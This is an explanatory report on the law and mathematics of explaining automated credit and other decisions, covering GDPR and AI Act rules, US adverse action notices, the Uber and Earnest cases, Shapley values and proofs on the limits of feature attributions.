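Special category data mostly affects whether a company may automate a decision. Article 22(4) of the GDPR bars automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the company needs suitable safeguards. An insurer that meets these conditions and scores people on their health records owes them the same "meaningful information about the logic involved" as the agency that scored CK owed him or her.

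Since February 2026, companies in the UK can automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. But Article 22B still prohibits automating decisions based even partly on special category data, with two exceptions. The first requires the person's explicit consent. The second requires a substantial public interest, and also either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. Companies owe the person the same information whether or not they use such data. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive goes further and bans the use of special category data in creditworthiness assessments altogether.

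Following these restrictions depends on recognising the data they cover, and data can reveal ethnicity without recording it directly. In 2022 the CJEU held, in a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption register (C-184/20), that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation count as special category data. A scoring model that infers illness from shopping records could raise the same issue, but the company may not know about the inference until someone explains the model.

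The UK regulator's guidance comes closest to a stricter standard of explanation. The ICO advises organisations that process social or demographic data to favour the most interpretable suitable model, because such data can carry bias. This is good-practice advice, and it does not follow the legal list of special category data. A postcode, for example, is demographic but is not by itself on that list. Including demographic data seems a better dividing line for explanations, since the district deduction would do its harm through a postcode.

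Checking a model for ethnic discrimination is also difficult because the tester needs to know people's ethnicity. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act to address this. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use special category data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and keep other parties from accessing them. A second paragraph extends the permission to other systems and to deployers, but does not oblige anyone to check for bias. The ban on access by other parties protects the people whose data are used, but it also makes it harder for an independent tester to repeat the check.

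### Rules about decisions and rules about training records

Four of the five rules in the table apply to a decision or assessment about a person, and the fifth, E-23, applies to a model. None of them entitles the people whose records trained the model to be told what the model learned from those records. For explanations, then, it is largely right that the law applies to the decision and not to the training data.

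Some rules do cover the data used to train models. The GDPR applies to training on personal data, so a patient can ask a hospital whether it uses her records and for what purpose. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality criteria for the data behind high-risk systems, although this duty has been postponed to December 2027. California requires a risk assessment from a business that processes sensitive personal information, or that uses personal information to train a system for significant decisions. To comply with these rules, organizations describe their data and record their precautions. A regulator could learn from these documents that a lender trained its model on ten years of loan files, but not how one borrower's file changed the model.

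### The €824,990,000 fine on Uber

The largest GDPR fine so far over automated decisions involved no special category data, according to the published account. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and their customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

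Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. The grounds included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch regulator found that drivers with low ratings also lost their accounts automatically, sometimes permanently. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

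The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving these decisions to software, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, so this part of the case concerned information that drivers should have received in advance. The published summaries contain no accusation that Uber gave a driver a false explanation.

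Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate and denied ever automating permanent deactivations. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud. Uber also said the policies "were discontinued years ago", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The digital rights group PersonalData.io, which had helped the drivers seek their data, welcomed the decision and is preparing a class action for compensation.

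PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the summary does not divide the fine between missing information and missing human review, and the split is not public. The GDPR's ceiling is 4% of worldwide turnover for both breaches, and the fine came to about 1.85% of Uber's turnover in 2025. In December 2023 the same authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, which is a rough clue that the missing human review accounts for most of the later fine. The cases differ in scope, though, so the comparison cannot give a percentage.

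The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, has since changed the rules for platform drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Article 22, however, may become weaker. The Commission has proposed changing it from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions, and stating that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

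### Matching explanation methods to legal text

A company that accepts its duty to explain still has to choose a method, because the statutes don't specify one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to derive the choice from the law. They scored ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted each property by how strongly they thought a given article of the AI Act required it, with full weight for mandatory properties and half weight for partly required ones.

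For Article 86, they consider it mandatory that an explanation names only inputs that influenced the output and ignores only inputs that did not. It must also be stable, so that similar cases receive similar explanations, and short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is partly required. The total is the average of three group scores, each on a scale up to 1. SHAP, a widely used way of calculating Shapley values, comes first:

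(faithfulness 1.00 + robustness 0.80 + brevity 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.80

Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, comes next, with 0.68. Applying the formula to the marks for DiCE, a method that generates counterfactual explanations, gives 0.67. DiCE scores well on faithfulness and brevity but gets the lowest mark for stability, because repeated runs can return different answers. That penalty is debatable, since two different counterfactuals can both be true, as in the example of the invented lender.

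The marks are the weakest part of the ranking. ChatGPT produced the first set, and the researchers then revised every mark by comparing the methods in the literature, without testing explanations of a particular model. The order stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks. SHAP received full marks for faithfulness on the assumption that it is calculated exactly, but the approximations common in practice can be less faithful. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance and present the ranking as a guide to promising methods.

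*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines instead whether existing methods are good enough. It compares the GDPR, product safety and liability law, and company directors' duty to check the advice they rely on. Each area of law requires different properties of an explanation, and existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, particularly on correctness and on showing how confident one can be in the explanation. Both findings can be true, since the best of ten methods may still fall short of what a court needs. A lender that adopts SHAP because it ranks first would still have to show that its explanation of a particular refusal is correct.

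## Credit refusals in the United States: turning a score into stated reasons

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, to require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The requirement long predates the use of SHAP to find those reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. This notification is called an adverse action notice, and lenders must also give one when they worsen the terms of someone's existing credit.

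Unlike CK, an American who is refused credit doesn't have to prove that a machine made the decision to get reasons for it. The reasons must come from what the loan officer reviewed or, if a scoring model decided, from what the model scored.

### What a notice has to contain

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, comes close to explicitly requiring faithfulness when it says that the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is an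 insufficient reason.

Regulation B requires a true list of the main factors, but the lender still need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or by how much. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which omits even the direction of the effect. The Austrian authority rejected roughly this kind of answer from KSV1870. A list contains fewer claims than a full explanation, so a lender has fewer ways to get it wrong, but the applicant also learns less.

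Requiring creditors to state their reasons was meant partly to deter discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites a 1976 Senate report for the argument that creditors would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. This works only if the stated reasons are faithful, since a lender could otherwise hide a discriminatory reason behind a lawful one. The notice is also meant to educate applicants, so that they can correct errors in their records and see where their applications fell short.

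### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons. It also reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation tools that only approximate a model, according to Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. In the second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms if the listed reasons are not the real ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

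The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation did not change. The withdrawal of 2023-03 makes little practical difference, because an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, already says that ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The withdrawal of the 2022 circular matters somewhat more, because the official interpretation does not tell lenders to validate an explanation tool, although a lender whose tool produces wrong reasons still breaks the accuracy rule.

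The CFPB then amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the amendment, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. The CFPB maintains that ECOA never allowed such a test. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, former CFPB official Brad Lipton said that the change invites large companies to discriminate and that courts may reject it. The amendment did not change the notice requirements. A notice that gives "address" as a reason can therefore still help an applicant argue that a lender deliberately used a district as a stand-in for race, but it is less useful under ECOA if the lender did not intend the unequal effect.

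### Earnest's drop-down menu

States can also act against inaccurate notices. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, as DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports. Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in unusual detail how false reasons can end up in a notice.

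Employees who declined an application by hand chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational data, including the rank of the applicant's school and the average loan default rate among its students, but various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had refused it "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

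The incomplete menu was a clerical fault that a longer menu would have fixed. The employee who had to guess at the reasons for the model's output faced a much harder problem because, according to the Attorney General, nobody at the company could look them up. Applicants could not notice either fault, since a notice that gave the wrong reason looked exactly like one that gave the right reason. Telling them apart took an investigation with access to Earnest's policies and internal messages.

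Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and must be able to validate each reason on every notice. Regulation B does not require interpretable models and accepts various methods for choosing reasons. The settlement binds only Earnest, but validating each reason is a much stricter standard than showing that an explanation tool is right on average. The Attorney General's complaint about school default rates relied on their unequal effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, the kind of argument that the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B, but her complaint about the notices relied on provisions that remain in the regulation.

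### From a score to a list of reasons

A lender with a complicated model can produce a notice in four steps:

1. It chooses a reference applicant, such as someone it approved or an average of several people.
2. It divides the gap between the two scores among the factors that differ.
3. It ranks the factors that pulled the applicant's score down and keeps up to four.
4. It translates each one into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "length of employment".

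Shapley values are a common way to do the second step. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In lending, the players are the factors and the payout is the gap in scores. The method starts with the reference applicant's data, switches the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score moves at each switch. Because the size of a move can depend on what has already changed, the method repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For factor i, the formula is

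φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before i.

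A hypothetical lender scores applicants only on income and debt, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The reference applicant scores exactly 50. Replacing only the reference income with the real applicant's income lowers the score to 40, and replacing only the debt lowers it to 35. With her own income and debt, the real applicant scores 10, and the lender refuses her.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
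|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 10: −30 |
| Debt first, then income | 35 to 10: −25 | 50 to 35: −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −17.5 | −22.5 |

The two values add up to −40, the whole gap between her score and the reference applicant's. Debt accounts for more of it, so the lender names debt as the main reason.

Low income alone lowers her score by 10 points, and high debt alone lowers it by 15. The remaining 15 points are lost only when the two occur together, and the method assigns half of them to each factor. Neural networks usually have many such joint effects, while a scorecard that simply adds up points has none.

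With two factors, the calculation needs four scores. Each additional factor doubles the number, so ten factors need 1,024. A model with several hundred inputs would need more scores than any computer could calculate. SHAP and similar software therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts.

The fourth step depends more on judgement than on mathematics. A model may treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, but a customer would probably want to read "late mortgage payments". Lenders group inputs this way even with older models. When a model has hundreds of inputs, they have to fit far more of them into the same four phrases.

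### A different reference, a different main reason

Suppose the lender now compares the same woman with a second reference applicant, who has the same debt as the first but earns more. This applicant scores 70. If only the income is changed to the woman's, the score is again 40. If only the debt is changed to hers, it is 55. If both are changed, it is still 10.

Income now lowers the score from 70 to 40 or from 55 to 10, an average of 37.5 points. Debt lowers it from 70 to 55 or from 40 to 10, an average of 22.5 points, as before. The main reason has changed from debt to income, although the model and the woman's circumstances are the same.

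Both rankings are correct, but they compare her with different people. Her debt hurt her score more than her income did relative to someone who only just passed, while her income hurt it more relative to someone who passed comfortably. If she kept her own debt, matching the second person's income would raise her score to 55 and get her the loan, but matching the first person's would raise it only to 35.

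The official interpretation allows a lender to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. If this lender's average applicant resembled the person who scored 70, the lender could probably defend either answer.

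The notice would name both factors here, so the woman would lose little except knowing which mattered more. The choice does more harm in a large model. A factor that drops from fourth place to fifth disappears from the notice, and the applicant has no reason to check whether the lender had the right figure for it.

### Tests on 3,000 refused applicants

In July 2023 the non-profit research group FinRegLab, working with Blattner and Spiess, published what was, to their knowledge, the only independent public evaluation of such tools for US consumer lending. Seven technology companies took part in the wider project, and five supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers added four versions of open-source tools. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the credit card models the researchers built ranged from a logistic regression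 (a conventional statistical model) with more than forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

The team trained the models on real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that best explained the refusal for each of 3,000 such people. Nobody knew the correct answers, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests.

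The look-alike test searched for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would accept that applicant. If it would, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. The change test moved the four inputs in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Both tests were also run with four inputs picked at random. The table gives average results for two kinds of tool. LIME scores many altered copies of an applicant and fits a simple formula to the results. "Raw SHAP" means tools that picked the four inputs with the largest Shapley values in the direction of refusal.

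| Method | Complex models: look-alikes accepted (lower is better) | Complex models: refusals reversed by the change (higher is better) | Logistic regression: look-alikes accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, raw SHAP clearly found inputs related to the refusal, while LIME did little better than chance. The results also depended on small choices in how a lender used SHAP. Some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their Shapley values, so an input that strongly helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. For these tools, the model accepted up to 24% of the look-alikes.

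Even with the best tools, changing the inputs they named reversed only 15% of refusals by complex models. The reasons may still be right, because many of the applicants were far above the 10% limit and a model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to any four. The test also changed each input alone, but paying down a credit card in real life improves several at once. Still, an applicant who fixes everything on her notice may well be refused again. When the companies had to suggest a realistic path to approval within a year, their proposals for complex models often failed unless they included many changes or implausibly large ones.

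Blattner and Spiess could compare the tools with one another and with chance, but could not establish that any tool had found the true main reasons. The credit bureau had also masked the descriptions of some inputs, so nobody could test the translation into reason codes, the step where Earnest's menu allegedly went wrong. They also warn that their models had not been refined as a lender's own model would be. Because the records end in 2017 and the tools date from 2023, the percentages are better evidence that the choice of tool matters than of how well current products work.

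Later developments have raised the standard of proof without providing a way to meet it. A 4% average in the look-alike test would not satisfy the Massachusetts settlement, which requires Earnest to be able to validate every reason on every notice. A refused applicant also could not run the tests, because they require access to the model and thousands of other people's credit records.

### Three measures of faithfulness that disagree

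On the logistic regression, the two tests ranked the tools in opposite orders. Raw SHAP did better at finding look-alikes whom the model also refused, and LIME did better at finding inputs that reversed the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that widely used measures of faithfulness can conflict in this way even when applied to the same explanations of the same output.

Their proof concerns three measures. Let x be the applicant's data and s(x) be how strongly the model supports its output, here a refusal. An explanation φ gives each factor a number, and R is the set of factors it lists as most important.

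**Infidelity** measures how badly the numbers predict what happens when the inputs change. For a change I to the inputs, the explanation predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each factor's number multiplied by the change in that factor, added together. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many changes, and lower is better:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

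**Sufficiency** measures how much support the refusal loses when only the named factors remain. Lower is better, because a small loss means that those factors were nearly enough for the result:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

**Comprehensiveness** measures how much support it loses when the named factors are taken away. Higher is better, because a large loss means that the result depended on them:

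comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

The look-alike test resembles sufficiency, since it holds the named inputs steady and lets everything else vary. The change test is closer to comprehensiveness.

The proof uses a model with four on-or-off inputs, which could represent four warning signs on a loan application. With all four present, the score for refusal is 20. Removing only the first sign lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The signs also interact. When only two are present, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth.

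Three explanations compete, and each names the two signs to which it gives the highest numbers.

| Explanation | Signs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each sign, so its infidelity is 0. But the two signs it names produce almost no support for refusal by themselves, so it comes last on sufficiency, with 20 − 1 = 19. B does best on sufficiency because it names the pair that gives the most support by itself. C names the pair whose removal lowers the score most, since only signs 1 and 2 are left and the score falls to 1.

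A single example proves that the measures can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do in real lending. The model in the proof does behave as most people would expect a credit model to, in that adding a warning sign never makes it less likely to refuse.

Other researchers have concluded from such conflicts that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", or that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal for certain neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues, who quote both assessments, reply that the measures share the basic standard that an explanation must make a true claim about how the model behaves. The measures conflict because an explanation seldom specifies its claim. For example, "debt and income" could mean that these two factors were enough for a refusal, or that the lender would not have refused without them. Someone has to decide which claim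 a notice makes before anyone can test whether it is true.

This account of the disagreement is convincing, but it also means that a lender free to choose the measure afterwards could pick one its explanations happen to pass.

### What the law can settle

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice and the legal rules for it can justify some of these choices. They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a customer would understand, uses Shapley values to divide the score gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among those factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

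They find good reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so it is natural to compare that person with someone who only just qualified. One of the two methods in the official interpretation does this, and the comparison also suits an applicant who wants to know where she fell short. For the invented lender, this favours using the person who scored 50 as the reference, which makes debt the main reason for refusal. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a choice, but the researchers' own example uses a person at a favourable 75th percentile on every input, who would probably score well above the pass mark.

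The purpose of the notice supports using a reference near the pass mark more strongly than the legal text does, since the interpretation also accepts a comparison with all applicants. A regulator could require lenders to use a reference near the pass mark, or at least to record which reference they used and why.

The law gives less help with joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the case for refusal, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the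 lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by how much correcting it alone would improve the score does not solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor, while Shapley values divide it between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting offers reasons for each method but does not settle the choice.

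A lender could still make its notices safer. After choosing the reasons with Shapley values, it could correct each remaining factor separately and add any that would have reversed the refusal alone. This would take only one extra score per factor, and the notice would include the wrong credit figure whenever correcting it alone would have reversed the refusal.

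## What mathematics proves about ranking the factors in a decision

A lender can correct one factor, rerun the model and find that the refusal disappears. It could not have learned this from the Shapley values, even with better software. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have proved limits on what anyone can infer from feature attributions, which are explanations, like Shapley values, that give each input a number. These limits matter to refused applicants because people commonly use the numbers to decide what to change.

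### One number for two opposite models

Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone. It gives 0.60 to an applicant who earns $30,000 and 0.40 to each of the reference applicants, who all earn $50,000. The shares in a Shapley explanation must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference average, so income, the only input, must receive +0.20.

At least two very different models fit that number:

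| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $31,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| $35,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| $50,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Income gets a score of +0.20 under both models, but a $1,000 raise would lower the applicant's risk under model A and increase it under model B. A neural network could learn model B's seemingly perverse increase from a few borrowers who earned about $35,000 and happened to default.

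Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same problem arises with any number of inputs. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The method must be complete, which means that the numbers add up to the gap between the person's output and the average output for the reference group:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the reference group

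The attribution method must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input must get the number it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference point to the person's data.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the person's value, with some of the reference group lying outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave one way near the person and another way elsewhere. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and ordinary neural networks can represent them.

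Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. The attribution depends partly on how the model treats the distant reference group, so bending the model out there changes the number without affecting what happens near the applicant. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot do better than guess how the model would react to a change in her income. In the notation of the theorem,

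specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For a reader who starts by assuming that more income lowers the risk, specificity is how often they keep that assumption when it is true, and sensitivity is how often they drop it when it is false. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, while always answering "it lowers the risk" scores 1 on specificity and 0 on sensitivity. No way of reading the attribution does better than these two strategies.

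Both rates describe the worst case over all the models in the class, and training may rarely produce a model as awkward as model B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on ten trained neural networks for each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on which way the output would move and on whether it would move much. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the model's slope at the person's own data, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

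The experiments on direction are a little unfair to SHAP because they assumed that a higher attribution means raising the input would raise the output. This fails even for model A, where the attribution of +0.20 arises because the applicant earns less than the reference group, and raising her income lowers her risk. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its reference point had every input at its lowest value, which puts everybody on the same side of it. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every rule for reading the attributions, including rules that take account of where the applicant stands relative to the reference point.

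The slope at $30,000 distinguishes the two models, since it is negative in A and positive in B, but it is reliable only for small changes in income. Under model B, the positive slope would discourage an applicant about to start a job paying $45,000, although her risk at that income would be only about 0.48.

### How simple a model has to be

Attributions work well for a model that only adds up points, such as a scorecard. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much more complicated a model can become before attributions stop working. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other cases that the result alone leaves open.

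SHAP and Anchors (which produces if-then rules) are uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative once the depth is limited. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative for smooth functions in general. Counterfactuals become informative when there is a limit on how fast the function's output can change, and gradients when there is also a limit on how sharply the function bends. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant "you would have been accepted with an income of 30,000", she knows how the model treats that case. She can't infer that it would accept her at 31,000 unless she knows something about how quickly its output can change.

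This result is more useful than a general warning about SHAP because a lender could limit the depth or steepness of its model, document that limit and share it with whoever reads the explanations. Günther and colleagues suggest adding such information. They also conjecture, more broadly, that only models that are already simple can have useful explanations of this type for everyone.

### Advice that has to jump

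Many applicants want to be told what to change to get a different decision, and they would also expect similar people to get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can meet both expectations.

An invented lender shows why. It scores each application by squaring the difference, in thousands of dollars, between the requested loan and $10,000, so loans near $10,000 score lowest. Each applicant needs at least one more point and can change the request by up to $2,000. Someone who asked for $9,000 scores 1. Asking for $7,000 would raise her score to 9, but asking for $11,000 would leave it at 1, so she has to ask for less. For the same reason, someone who asked for $11,000 has to ask for more. Someone who asked for exactly $10,000 can ask for either more or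 less.

The number attached to the loan amount must therefore be negative at $9,000 and positive at $11,000. If it changes gradually, it has to pass through zero somewhere in between. An applicant who asked for that amount would conclude that the loan amount makes no difference, even though changing it would get her the point she needs. If the number jumps suddenly instead, two applicants who asked for almost the same amount get opposite advice.

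Counterfactual explanations always offer a change that works, if one is within reach, but a small change in the input can abruptly change the explanation. SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's slope over slightly altered copies of the input, avoids these jumps, but it gives the $10,000 applicant exactly zero, which suggests no change to make. The theorem doesn't prove that every model has this problem, but one squared term is enough to cause it.

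Van Erven had run into a version of this problem when he tried to get a Dutch railway card. An automated check kept rejecting his photograph, and he couldn't work out why. The researchers built a similar check that measured the contrast between a person and the background. For one rejected picture, darkening the background would have helped, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't show what to change.

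Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability before useful advice, which seems right for a refused applicant. They also suggest keeping more of both by reporting every direction of change that works. The invented lender could tell people requesting close to $10,000 to ask for either less or more. This complicates the ranking of methods for Article 86 of the AI Act, because that ranking treated similar explanations for similar cases as mandatory. A company that also wants its explanations to help people change the outcome may be unable to meet that standard with a single answer.

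### Showing that a decision was wrong

A person who contests a refusal wants to show that it was mistaken. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods cannot show this, even with the help of common sense.

Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, and she rightly finds this absurd. She has then shown that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among cases like hers, but her own refusal could still be correct. Similar results have been proved for counterfactuals, where a nearly identical person would have been accepted, and for Anchors, where the model's rule contradicts a good reason for approval. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so the applicant has a weak case.

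They propose three kinds of evidence that would support reversing a decision. The first comes from training many models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed. If 60 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 40 approve her, then at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. The chance that the lender's model misjudges her is therefore at least 40%, assuming her data are right and the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.

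An applicant could also prove that the lender used a wrong figure and that the model would accept her with the right one. To do this, she would need "what-if" access, which would let her submit a limited number of altered applications. Or she could present relevant facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. That is much more than the CJEU required of D&B, since the judges accepted that describing how different data would have changed the result could be enough. The researchers acknowledge that training extra models would cost money and that what-if access might expose trade secrets.

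Their argument covers only decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standard, such as refusing someone whose true risk is below the cutoff. They deliberately leave out discrimination cases, where a faithful explanation could be the evidence an applicant needs.

### How often the methods disagree

In an early study of disagreement between explanation methods, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had seen different methods explain the same prediction differently. One recalled a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusal.

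The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some people. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with twenty inputs. In a test on news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with the same large regions.

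In a separate survey, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and could hide the strange behaviour that an explanation ought to expose. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no method for resolving them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The survey was small and dates from 2022, so it may not describe current practice.

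Later work has found further sources of disagreement:

- **The type of model.** *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based, linear and neural models that made the same predictions. Their SHAP explanations differed across every boundary between types, and random variation in training did not account for it.
- **The grouping of inputs.** *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting numbers into bands, as credit agencies often do. With three bands of equal width, about 5% of the total SHAP attribution typically shifted. This was enough to reorder the middle of the ranking, but the top three inputs stayed in place.
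- **The method.** *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all settings, and warned against choosing one by its reputation.

The result on grouping is fairly reassuring when a notice lists only three reasons. The fourth reason, or one that just misses the list, could depend on how the lender rounded the applicant's income.

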